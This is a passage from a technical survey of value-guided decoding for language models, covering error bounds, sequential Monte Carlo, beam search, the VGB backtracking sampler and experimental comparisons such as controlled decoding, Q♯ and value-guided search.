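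Their lower bound is more troubling because it covers every sampler, including those that backtrack. In the worst case, the sampler needs time of order $(1+\varepsilon)^{2H/3}$, which is about $6\times10^{13}$ for a 10% one-step error ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and $H = 500$ steps. Avoiding exponential growth requires a one-step error of order $1/H$. The bound doesn't rule out guarantees for estimates that stay within a fixed factor of the truth, but a small one-step error doesn't ensure this. One-step errors in the same direction can multiply, so an estimate with a 2% error at each of 500 steps can be wrong by a factor of about 20,000 at the start.

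### Error measures that are too weak

Developers usually can't establish an error bound that holds for every partial response. Rohatgi and colleagues consider three weaker conditions and construct cases in which no efficient decoder can succeed under any of them, however it uses the values.

The first is a small relative error on average over the reference model's partial responses. Suppose a response has 40 binary tokens, which the reference model picks at random. One response, made of twenty 0s followed by a secret sequence, has a weight of about 1. The other responses that start with twenty 0s each have a weight of about one in a million, and the rest have none. The target returns the secret response half the time. An estimate that is exact for the first 20 tokens and then ignores the secret has an average relative error below one in a million, because the reference model almost never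 starts with twenty 0s. But since the estimate contains no information about the secret, for some choice of it the decoder returns the right response at most once in a million attempts. Even a decoder that could check final rewards would have to try on the order of a million endings.

A small additive error on every partial response does not guarantee accurate decoding. Suppose one 40-token response has weight 1 and all others have weight 0. The exact values of its early fragments are then tiny, so an estimate that is zero for the first 20 tokens and exact afterwards is off by at most one in a million, yet the decoder has to guess those 20 tokens. Part of the problem is that a bound on additive error ignores scale, since halving every weight halves the error but leaves the target distribution unchanged.

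Rohatgi and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If the error is always below $\varepsilon$ times the reference model's average weight for the prompt, adding this limit to every estimate makes the values accurate enough for their backtracking guarantee. However, the developer must know the average weight, and the limit is strict on hard prompts. If the reference model succeeds 1% of the time and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the estimated success probability of every partial response must be within half a percentage point of the true value.

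The third condition is a small mean squared error in the soft value, or equivalently in the log of $W$. For 100 tokens, the construction has a root mean squared error of at most 0.001 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, both on the reference model's output and on the target's. The target returns one secret response almost half the time, but for some choice of the secret, any decoder that relies on the values returns it with probability at most $2^{-99}$. Bounding the average fourth power of the error, or any other fixed power, doesn't prevent this failure.

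This last result uses $\beta\approx0.0003$, a setting so strong that an error of 0.001 changes a weight by a factor of about 40. It also assumes that the decoder can't check final rewards. Rohatgi and colleagues expect a similar result for decoders that can, but they don't prove one. Still, the result shows a difference between steering and choosing among finished responses, where mean squared error on the reference model's output was enough for the regret bounds of Huang and colleagues. That average is a poor measure of the error on the unusual partial responses that steering produces.

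### What regression training controls

Developers commonly train value functions by sampling complete responses from the reference model and using least squares to fit the value of each fragment to the final reward. With unlimited data and realizability, this gives the exact values. With limited data, it bounds an additive error averaged over the reference model's output, a guarantee that combines the weaknesses of the first two conditions.

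The three-letter task shows that a value network can fail to guide the decoder even when its training loss is close to the minimum. With 20 letters, the reference model avoids $c$ about three times in 10,000. Suppose a network gives the same value to all partial strings of the same length, for the first ten letters. Its mean squared error at each of those lengths is at most 0.000005 higher than that of the exact values, but the decoder gets no guidance for those ten letters and has a 98% chance of writing a $c$, which makes the string unacceptable.

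The training target affects which error is small. According to Zhu and Lu, fitting each value to the values one step later controls the one-step error, while regression on final results comes closer to controlling the error against the true value. Neither method ensures a small error on every partial response. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training satisfies even the conditions that their backtracking method needs.

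### Do real value models make these errors?

The secret-sequence examples are worst cases. They show that a small average error alone can't guarantee good decoding, but a trained network may generalise well to fragments that are rare in its training data. The late-value example is more realistic, because the effect of a choice is often easier to recognise after the next step.

Rohatgi and colleagues reproduced the delay with trained networks. In their parity task, every fifth token reveals whether the sum of the previous four is odd, and a response succeeds only if every such sum is even. The fourth token in each group determines whether the sum is even, but judging that token requires computing a parity, which is hard for neural networks to learn. The networks learned to estimate values at the fifth token of each group long before they could do so at the fourth. During that period, an unassisted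 decoder has to guess the fourth token in each group, so with eight groups it succeeds about once in 256 attempts.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) found a related delay in a test on strings of balanced brackets. The researchers took unfinished strings for which a trained language model had generated a wrong next token. Sampling again from the same point gave a correct completion 33% of the time. Deleting one token first raised this to only 37%, but deleting eight raised it to 79%. These results suggest that the trouble often began several tokens before the first outright mistake, although the errors were the language model's and not a value function's.

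For the three-letter task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained small networks on 500 to 10,000 sampled strings. Token-by-token guidance ended up further from the target than backtracking, and the gap widened with length. The strings had at most ten letters, so the experiment supports the direction the theory predicts but can't confirm the rate of growth at realistic lengths.

Larger value models also have noisy training data. In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, Sun, Li and colleagues attribute much of the error in such models to the small number of completions that developers can sample for each fragment. If the true chance of success is 10%, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A network can average out some of this noise across similar fragments, but a relative error of 10% on every fragment would be remarkably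 good.

Fitting values to later estimates avoids the need to generate complete responses, but errors can accumulate during training. In general reinforcement learning, *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the accumulated error grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$ if the one-step errors are random and only weakly correlated, and in proportion to $H$ if they are systematic. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that errors accumulated in experiments, and that larger networks or lower learning rates reduced this little, if at all. Neither paper tested language-model decoding, where one-step training could add these errors to those that arise during generation.

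Value errors accumulate with the number of steering decisions, which can be much smaller than the number of tokens. In the three-letter example with a 10% error, steering each letter of a 500-letter string gives a distance of 0.41 from the target. Choosing blocks of five letters reduces this to 0.19, because only the last letter of each block is biased, but the decoder then has to draw about eight blocks for each one it keeps. With blocks of 50 letters the distance would be 0.06, but fewer than two blocks in a billion would contain no $c$.

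## What search over partial responses can guarantee

Token-by-token guidance can't revise a token once it's chosen, so it can't correct a mistake caused by a bad value estimate. Search methods use extra computation to compare several partial responses or delete tokens that turn out badly. The theorems below mostly bound the distance between a method's output distribution and the tilted distribution for the reward that defines the values. That reward may be a proxy.

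### Coverage per token and per response

The earlier comparison between rejecting complete responses and exact token-by-token guidance used two coefficients, sequence-level and action-level coverage:

$$C_{\text{seq}}=\max_y\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad C_{\text{act}}=\max_{h,\,y_{1:h}}\frac{\pi_\beta(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}.$$

If the reference model writes 30 random bits and only the string of thirty 0s is acceptable, the target distribution doubles the probability of each correct bit, so $C_{\text{act}}=2$. Over the whole string, these factors multiply to $C_{\text{seq}}=2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* counts calls to the model in this example. On average, generating complete strings until one is acceptable takes $30\cdot2^{30}$ calls, or about 32 billion, while checking each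 bit with a perfect verifier takes 60.

$C_{\text{act}}$ can exceed $C_{\text{seq}}$, contrary to what Rohatgi and colleagues state, because it is a maximum over every fragment, including poor ones. Suppose the first token is $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. Every response that starts with $a$ is acceptable, but after $b$ only one next token in 100 is. The target makes that token 100 times as likely after $b$, so $C_{\text{act}}=100$, while $C_{\text{seq}}$ is only 1.98. Value guidance therefore doesn't always require less computation.

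### What is impossible without good values

The query-complexity paper also proves that some tasks are hard for every algorithm that can only call the reference model. In its construction, the model writes 29 random bits and then a last bit that makes the sum odd, except after one secret 29-bit string, where it makes the sum even. The task is to produce a string with an even sum that the model could write, and only one string qualifies. Calls on other strings show only that they are not the secret. The theorem gives a minimum of $2^{29}$ expected calls, but the correct figure is about $2^{28}$, or 268 million, because a search in random order finds the secret halfway through on average.

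The paper's process verifier accepts a fragment if any continuation satisfies the constraint, whether or not the model could generate that continuation. It doesn't help here, because any 29 bits can be continued to reach an even sum. But an exact value function helps, because it averages over the continuations the reference model would generate and is therefore zero for every fragment that departs from the secret.

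Yes-or-no answers also leave out what proportion of a partial response's completions are acceptable. If the reference model writes three random bits and the response must contain a 0, the target gives each of the seven acceptable strings probability 14.3%. A decoder that redraws only the bits the verifier rejects returns 110 with probability 25% and each of the others with probability 12.5%.

Estimated values alone don't make sampling efficient either. Zhu and Lu consider value estimates that change by at most a factor of $L$ from one step to the next but have no other guarantee of accuracy. In the worst case, any sampler needs time of order $L^{2H/3}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For $L=2$ and $H=30$, this is about a million.

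### Blockwise best-of-n

In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, each selection is a best-of-$K$ among continuations, so the KL bound for best-of-$n$ applies to every block. Divergences add up over a response, so for $B$ blocks

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le B\left(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\right).$$

For a 200-token clinical note in ten blocks with $K=16$, the limit is 18.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-16 generates the same number of tokens but stays within 1.84 nats, and best-of-$n$ would need about 250 million samples to reach 18.4. Blockwise selection is therefore a much stronger search for the same number of generated tokens. It also weakens the protection against rare failures, since a response can become up to $16^{10}$ times as likely instead of 16 times.

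In the example with thirty 0s, if the values are exact, drawing 200 samples of each five-bit block finds the right string 99% of the time and generates 6,000 bits in total.

If the expected-reward values are exact, blockwise selection never lowers the expected reward, because the best of $K$ blocks has, on average, at least as high a value as a single draw. If every value may be wrong by up to $\delta$, each selection can lower the expected reward by up to $2\delta$ compared with a single draw. For a ten-block response with $\delta=0.01$, the expected reward could fall up to 0.2 below the reference model's.

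### Beam search with exact values can still fail

Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the $W$ with the highest values. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which it discards every good response even though each value is the exact expected reward.

In a 20-bit version, the reference model picks each bit at random. A response that starts with 0 has reward 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Every response that starts with 1 has reward 1/512. The expected reward is therefore 1/1,024 after a first 0 and 1/512 after a first 1, and it stays the same through the tenth bit. By then there are 512 fragments that start with 1, all with a higher expected reward than any fragment that starts with 0. A beam of width 512 or less therefore drops every fragment that could lead to a reward of 1, and ends with a reward of 1/512.

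A sampler that chooses each bit at random, in proportion to the bit's probability times its value, starts with 0 a third of the time. When it does, it always generates the zeros at the end, so its expected reward is about 0.33. Blockwise best-of-16 with one-bit blocks fails like beam search, because it starts with 1 in all but one in 65,536 runs.

Beam search fails here because the expected reward describes how the reference model would finish the response, but beam search chooses the later tokens itself. With the maximum value $V_{\max}$, even a beam of width one would succeed. With the soft value, beam search can still earn less than sampling from the tilted distribution. In a variant with $\beta=0.08$ and a reward of 0.5 for every response that starts with 1, beam search earns 0.50 and sampling earns 0.67. Beam search earns more than sampling on other problems, so neither method is always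 better.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo also keeps several partial responses, called particles, but it selects among them at random. With $\hat W$ as the estimated weight of a fragment, each step works as follows:

1. The reference model adds one token to each of the $N$ particles.
2. Each particle gets the weight $\hat W(\text{new fragment})/\hat W(\text{old fragment})$.
3. The decoder draws $N$ particles with replacement, in proportion to these weights.

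The search copies promising partial responses and tends to drop poor ones. With only one partial response, or particle, there is no other to replace it, so the result is just a sample from the reference model.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the output's total variation distance from the target is at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}(1+\chi^2)}{N}},\qquad \chi^2=\max_h\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\left[\frac{\hat W}{W}\right]\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\left[\frac{W}{\hat W}\right]-1\right\},$$

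where the averages are over the first $h$ tokens of responses from the tilted distribution. The theorem assumes exact weights for complete responses. For fragments it needs only average accuracy, but on the target's output, which developers can't sample directly.

In the earlier three-letter example, where a response is acceptable if it contains no $c$, $C_{\text{act}}=1.5$. For responses of 100 letters and exact values, the bound requires 1.5 million particles to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1, while exact token-by-token guidance needs only one particle.

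Some of this computation is unavoidable with this method. With four particles, there is a 71% chance that all four draw a $c$ at the same step somewhere in the 100 letters, leaving no acceptable particle to copy. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with exact values, the number of particles must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt H$ in the worst case.

The remedy is to redraw each token until it passes a test based on its value, instead of accepting whatever the reference model writes. Using one particle is then the same as token-by-token guidance, so the samples are exact if the values are. The new bound on the distance from the target is the sum of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ over all steps, divided by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of particles. If the value estimate is 10% too high after every $a$ except at the last letter, about 2,200 particles guarantee a distance of at most 0.1. The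 bound is still loose, since the distance in this example is only 0.19 with a single particle.

A third version applies when every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth. It restarts the whole procedure at random, and its error falls exponentially with the number of restarts. It needs on the order of $H$ particles, up to logarithmic factors, and they can run in parallel.

Zhu and Lu assume instead that the values are nearly consistent from one step to the next. With a one-step error of $\varepsilon$ and values that change by at most a factor of $L$ per step, a distance of $\delta$ requires at most

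$$N=\frac{L^6H(1+\varepsilon)^{6(H-1)}}{2\delta}$$

particles. For $L=2$, 30 steps and $\delta=0.1$, this is about 54,000 particles if $\varepsilon$ is 1%, but 150 billion if it is 10%. A step here can be a sentence, so 30 steps may cover a long response. As in their lower bound, only a one-step error of order $1/H$ avoids exponential growth.

Golowich and colleagues also show that any method that selects particles without looking ahead needs at least $\log H/(4\log\log H)$ particles, so the number must grow with $H$. This bound matters in principle but not at realistic lengths, since it doesn't reach two particles until responses have about 200 billion tokens.

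They tested the premises in a setting where the target was known. The reference model was Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target was the same model with a different prompt. Across 50 variants with 32 particles, sampling errors tended to be larger when value errors were larger. A separate test found the same pattern for worse coverage. On maths problems, however, accuracy was often higher when the estimated $\chi^2$ was larger. They suspect that more extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions faster but also remove some kinds of correct solution. That loss doesn't matter to someone who only wants one correct answer, but it is still an error under the theorem.

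### VGB, a random walk that deletes tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), a method that keeps a single partial response and can shorten it. It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them.

At a fragment $y_{1:h}$, the walk stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses between deleting the latest token and adding a new one, in proportion to these weights:

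$$\begin{aligned}\text{delete }y_h:&\quad\hat W(y_{1:h}),\\ \text{add }y_{h+1}:&\quad\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1}\mid y_{1:h})\,\hat W(y_{1:h+1}).\end{aligned}$$

An empty response has nothing to delete, and a complete response can only lose its last token. If the values are exact, the weights for adding tokens sum to $\hat W(y_{1:h})$, so the walk is as likely to add a token as to delete one. It deletes more often when the next tokens are worth less than the current fragment's value implies.

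Consider a response of two tokens, each $a$ or $b$, which the reference model picks at random. The response $ab$ is unacceptable and has weight 0, while the other three have weight 1, so the target returns each of those a third of the time. The correct value of a first $a$ is 0.5 and that of a first $b$ is 1, but suppose the estimate is 1 for both. When the walk moves, it does so with these probabilities:

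| Current fragment | Delete a token | Add $a$ | Add $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none to delete | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $a$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Any complete response | 1 | not possible | not possible |

One possible run adds $a$, deletes it and then adds $b$ twice. Token-by-token guidance, which would have had to continue from the overrated $a$, returns $aa$ half the time, and $ba$ and $bb$ a quarter of the time each.

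### Why exact final rewards correct errors made midway

In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a fragment $y_{1:h}$ and its parent, the fragment one token shorter, equally often in both directions. The frequency is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})\hat W(y_{1:h})$. The time it spends at any fragment is proportional to the total for all the links that meet there. A complete response $y$ has only one link, so its share of the time is proportional to

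$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

if the decoder uses the exact final reward. This is the tilted distribution. Errors in the middle change how long the walk spends on fragments and how quickly it settles down, but not the relative frequencies of complete responses. In the example, $aa$, $ba$ and $bb$ each get the same share despite the wrong estimate for $a$.

This holds only if the walk runs long enough. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first complete response, which saves time but leaves some bias. In the two-token example, that rule returns $aa$ 40% of the time and each of the other two responses 30% of the time. This is closer to the target than token-by-token guidance, but not exact.

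### How long the walk takes

The main theorem assumes exact final rewards and estimates within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth for every fragment. A run then needs about

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$$

steps, up to constants and logarithms. It ends at a complete response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, and given that it does, the output's distance from the target is at most $\delta$. Even if every value could be wrong by a factor of two, the number of steps would only be 16 times as large as for exact values, whereas the distance for token-by-token guidance can grow with $\sqrt H$.

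The form of the bound comes from how easily the walk can leave a branch of the tree. A branch contains all the responses that start with a certain fragment, and $w$ is the weight of the link from that fragment to its parent. The links at each deeper level of the branch have a total weight of at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2w$. There are at most $H$ levels, so a walk in the branch leaves it at each step with an average long-run probability of at least $1/(4H(1+\varepsilon)^2)$. By the standard theory of random walks, the time until the walk's position depends little on where it started is at most roughly the inverse square of this lower bound, which gives $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$.

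For a 200-token note and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 59,000 steps before constants and logarithms. The guaranteed chance of ending at a complete note is only 1 in 1,760, so a developer may need many runs, which brings the total number of steps to order $H^3$. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses reduces the total to order $H^2$.

Even with exact values, the average number of moves grows quadratically with response length. The length of the fragment goes up or down by one with equal probability, and such a walk takes $H^2$ moves on average to first reach length $H$. This is 250,000 moves for a 500-token response, while token-by-token guidance takes 500 and is also exact when the values are exact. Blocks of 50 tokens would reduce the average to 100 moves, but finding a suitable block could take many more draws.

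### A weaker guarantee for average errors

A second theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes that, at every length, $\hat W/W$ and $W/\hat W$ both average at most $1+\varepsilon$ over fragments of responses drawn from the tilted distribution. Unlike the first, it doesn't require every estimate to be accurate. It also doesn't require exact final rewards.

The conclusion is about coverage of the target instead of distance from it. Except for a fraction $\delta$ of the target's output, every response satisfies

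$$\hat\pi(y)\ge\frac{\delta}{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}\,\pi_\beta(y).$$

For $H=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, VGB could produce a typical response from the target 58,000 times less often than the target does. The number of steps is of order $H^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$, or nearly $2\times10^{14}$ for these values. The theorem shows that average accuracy is enough for a polynomial number of steps, but it doesn't describe a usable algorithm at this length.

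Coverage is still useful when a program can check the final answer. In this example, running VGB about 134,000 times and keeping a correct response gives a success rate within 0.2 of the tilted distribution's. Under the same average condition, Golowich and colleagues guarantee a small distance from the tilted distribution, which is stronger than coverage, but their sequential Monte Carlo method needs the exact final weights.

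### Experiments with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues first tested VGB on synthetic strings. On the three-letter task, the number of steps it took grew roughly with the square of the string length when the value networks were trained on 10,000 strings, and could grow considerably faster when they were trained on fewer. On the parity task, where the networks learned some values later than others, VGB found successful responses in less wall-clock time than token-by-token guidance, except early in training. Its advantage increased with string length.

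In the bracket task, a small transformer had to complete a 17-token opening that was unlike its training data. The value networks learned from 10,000 of the transformer's own completions. The table shows the results for 3,000 completions per method, generated without access to the true reward.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
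| Token-by-token guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Blockwise best-of-8, one-token blocks | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Blockwise best-of-32, eight-token blocks | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Blockwise best-of-8 was more accurate than VGB and took about a third of the steps, but it kept returning the same few answers. VGB's advantage was that it combined high accuracy with variety, but it took 23 times as many steps as token-by-token guidance. Adding momentum, which makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra steps.

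A second bracket test used true final rewards and measured how well the positions of the opening brackets matched the target. The average error over twelve openings was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for token-by-token guidance. The version of VGB with momentum was no better than token-by-token guidance. VGB took 416 steps on average, while drawing complete responses until one was correct took 604 and has no distributional error. For responses this short, VGB's modest saving is hard to justify given its error. The theory predicts a much larger saving for long responses, which this experiment didn't include.

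The third task was to write a test case for a short Python function with Qwen2.5-0.5B, in at most 32 tokens. With true final rewards, VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better than token-by-token guidance did, with an error of 70 compared with 92, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods did not differ clearly in the types of object or in the share of distinct test cases. In a related test, VGB's accuracy advantage disappeared when the value network received only the model's internal state at the latest token instead of an average over all tokens so far.

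A simpler form of backtracking also helped in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. When a trained verifier rejects a fragment, the decoder deletes a fixed number of tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely ones and continues. On bracket-sequence openings that had previously led to errors, allowing four deletions of six tokens each raised accuracy from 33% to 92%. On Python test cases with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, the share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66% to 71%. With random scores in place of the verifier's, the share was 66%, so the improvement depended on the trained verifier. This method has no guarantee about its output distribution, but it needs far fewer extra steps than VGB.

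### When the final reward is a proxy

When no program can check the answer exactly, as with a clinical note, only a proxy reward is available, and VGB converges to the proxy's tilted distribution. The earlier bound for consistent values still applies, so a 10% error in the final weights moves the result at most 0.05 from the true target. But at $\beta=0.1$, a proxy error of 0.5 changes the weight by a factor of about 150, which makes the bound uninformative.

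Average accuracy on the reference model's output doesn't help much either. As with best-of-$n$, the proxy's error can be larger on the selected responses, and in the example with thirty 0s it can grow by a factor as large as $\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or about 33,000. Search gets its exponential saving by reaching responses the reference model would almost never write, which are also the ones where the proxy's accuracy is hardest to check.

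Better search can therefore produce worse notes. In the earlier example, where one output in a thousand is bad but has the highest proxy score, best-of-16 returns a bad output at most 1.6% of the time. As VGB runs longer, its rate of bad outputs approaches that of the proxy's tilted distribution, which is 96% at $\beta=0.1$ but only 0.7% at $\beta=0.5$. More accurate search doesn't limit over-optimisation, so a developer who uses VGB with a proxy has to limit it through $\beta$.

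## What happens to value-guided decoding in experiments

Learned value functions have raised single-sample accuracy by up to nine percentage points on maths problems with checkable answers, and have beaten majority voting by up to six points with equal sampling budgets. Chat results range from large gains to none, and best-of-$n$ often does better when it gets more compute. Some of this spread arises because several studies score responses with the same reward that guided the decoder.

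### The original controlled decoding tests

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google model, as both the reference model and the starting point for the value network. Their first reward was response length, so the proxy and true rewards were identical. Blockwise selection with six candidates per block reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Token-by-token guidance had a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than DPO.

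For helpful and harmless chat, a learned reward model supplied the training signal and the much larger PaLM 2-L judged the answers. Token-by-token guidance was only slightly better than the baselines. Blockwise selection helped substantially but had a lower win rate than best-of-$n$ at the same divergence. The same was true for summaries. One likely cause is a weak value network, which agreed with human preferences on finished responses 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it.

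The comparison at equal divergence also puts blockwise selection at a disadvantage. The researchers measured divergence for token-by-token guidance but used the upper-bound formula for best-of-$n$ and for blocks. That formula overstates the divergence when some candidates are identical, which happens more often in short blocks. For a 64-token answer with four candidates per block, it gives 1.3 nats for 32-token blocks and 10.2 nats for four-token blocks. Their finding that shorter blocks have worse trade-offs may therefore be partly an artefact of the formula. At equal compute, with four candidates each and a DPO model as the starting point, the two methods performed about equally well.

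### Transfer decoding and its rivals

Chakraborty and colleagues tested transfer decoding in six setups with reference models of about 7 billion parameters. Its average reward was up to 1.45 times that of controlled decoding, measured by the same reward that guided transfer decoding. GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good as controlled decoding's on 65% to 67% of 300 prompts. Compared with the DPO models whose values it used, the figure was 70% to 77%.

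According to a footnote, the code for controlled decoding was unavailable, so the researchers tested an approximation without training its adapter module. The results are therefore weak evidence of how controlled decoding would perform with a properly trained value network. The comparison with DPO is more useful because it shows what steering adds to the borrowed model.

Even that comparison is weaker than it looks, because these "win-tie" rates count every tie as a success. Two equally good methods that tied on a third of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 67%. Equal quality could also explain the DPO results, but only if the methods tied on 40% to 55% of prompts.

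The experiments also did not compare transfer decoding with best-of-$n$ at equal compute. For a long response, transfer decoding generates so many completions that the same compute would allow best-of-$n$ with a very large $n$.

### Rewards trained on fragments

Rashid and colleagues compared their reward model, which was trained on fragments, with ARGS, controlled decoding and best-of-10. A separate reward model scored 100 responses per method. The table shows the average scores, which have standard errors of at most 0.33.

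| Task and reference model | Reference model | Controlled decoding | ARGS | Fragment-trained reward | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT2-large | −0.11 | 0.32 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −1.42 | −1.08 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| UltraFeedback requests, Zephyr-7B | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

ARGS always took the highest-scoring token in this comparison, while the fragment-trained method sampled. When both took the highest-scoring token, the fragment-trained reward scored 2.06 on summaries and 0.21 on UltraFeedback, but it scored −0.97 on dialogue, the same as ARGS. The evidence that training on fragments helps is therefore limited, even though the theoretical objection to whole-response reward models is sound.

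Best-of-10 clearly beat guidance on dialogue and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 also preferred it, by 53% to 36% on dialogue and 52% to 29% on UltraFeedback. But Rashid and colleagues estimate that best-of-10 added 900% to the compute needed to generate text with Llama-2-7B, while guidance added 47%. On summaries, where the scorer was large relative to the language model, guidance added 430% but still matched best-of-10 with about half the total compute.

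### Expected reward or soft value on maths problems

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the soft value guides decoding better than the expected reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter network to guide Llama models at $\beta=0.1$, checked the final answers and measured the KL divergence. The last column below gives the score of Q♯ on $J_\beta$, which is its accuracy minus $\beta$ times the divergence.

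| Task and reference model | Reference accuracy | Expected-reward guidance | Q♯ | $J_\beta$ for Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8%, 6.39 nats | 78.4%, 2.65 nats | 0.52 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5%, 7.43 nats | 85.1%, 3.67 nats | 0.48 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9%, 15.27 nats | 27.1%, 7.14 nats | −0.44 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3%, 26.8 nats | 46.7%, 8.69 nats | −0.40 |

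Q♯ was slightly more accurate in all four cases, with less than half the divergence in each. This fits the prediction that expected-reward guidance steers too hard when success is likely. In a path-finding puzzle with a single correct route, both kinds of guidance did about equally well. That also fits the theory, because they rank tokens in the same order on right-or-wrong tasks.

However, the output of Q♯ was far from the tilted distribution. The reference model has no divergence from itself, so its score on $J_\beta$ equals its accuracy. That score is higher than the score for Q♯ in every row, although exact soft values would give the highest possible score. If the reported divergences cover whole responses, the shortfall identity implies that the output of Q♯ was at least 1.7 nats from the tilted distribution in the first row and at least 8.4 nats in the last. Some of the gap may come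 from the sampling settings, which excluded the least likely tokens, but errors in the learned values probably contribute too.

Expected-reward guidance gave clearer evidence of such errors. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell below the reference model's when the guidance was strong. This could not happen with exact values and ordinary sampling.

Zhou and colleagues also used their network to select among finished answers. Best-of-8 from the unguided Llama 3 model reached 85.9% on GSM8K, compared with 78.4% for a single guided answer. Guiding all eight answers raised best-of-8 accuracy only to 86.0%, and on MATH with Llama 3.1 it was 54.0% with or without guidance. Guidance did add two to three points with majority voting. Guidance with a network of the same size also raised the accuracy of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

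### Searching over long blocks

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied value guidance to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value network on 2.5 million solutions to maths problems. Their search keeps many partial solutions, samples two continuations of up to 4,096 tokens from each, and retains those with the highest values. It then chooses the answer by a vote over the finished solutions, weighted by their values.

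The test set contained 120 problems from four school maths competitions. With a budget of 256 generations, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had the following average accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One response | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by value | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search, then weighted vote | 45.7% |

(The paper's abstract lists a budget of 64 for the 45.7% result, but the results table lists 256.) The last three methods generate roughly the same number of tokens, and the value network adds less than 1% to the compute. Weighting the votes therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the improvement over majority voting, and guiding the search accounts for another 2.5. The 2.5-point gain is uncertain because the two accuracies have reported margins of 1.0 and 1.4 points. With three other scoring models, guiding the search added only 0.4 to 1.7 points.

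The full method also beat majority voting with larger models, by 5.9 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 at 14 billion. At 14 billion, it scored lower than majority voting on one of the four competitions, 59.6% against 67.0%. The network had learned to predict how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model finishes correctly, and those predictions may be less accurate for a stronger model. The sampling budgets also differed between model sizes, so model size may not explain the smaller gain.

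Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best in these experiments. This is consistent with the theory that value errors accumulate with the number of steering decisions, because with blocks this long, even a long solution involves only a few decisions. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not measure the value errors, so other explanations remain possible.

### A model that controlled decoding did not improve

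In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that controlled decoding brought no meaningful gain for Llama3-8B-Instruct. They trained its value network on ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts. With the Skywork-Llama reward model, the average reward fell quickly as guidance became stronger. With UltraRM, the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06. Using more training data or changing the learning rate or network architecture didn't help.

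On Qwen3-8B, controlled decoding raised the average reward modestly, from 2.76 to 3.09 on one dataset and from 2.95 to 3.10 on another. ARGS raised it on both Qwen3-8B and Llama, including from −0.24 to 1.87 for Llama on the first dataset.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the value network was applied to unfamiliar fragments because Llama's responses to the test prompts differed too much from its responses to the training prompts. ARGS avoids this problem because it applies the reward model directly instead of using a separate value network. Another possible cause is that steering itself produces unusual fragments, which would explain why stronger guidance made the Skywork results worse. Q♯ addresses this second problem by collecting new data in each round.

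The paper calls the failure a fundamental limitation of controlled decoding, but its evidence suggests that the learned values are a more likely cause than the decoding rule. If a decoder samples with exact values, the expected reward cannot fall, though this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the tested decoder, which took the highest-scoring token. The researchers could check the explanation by sampling completions from test fragments and comparing the completions' average reward with the network's predictions.

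### Opposite results from another laboratory

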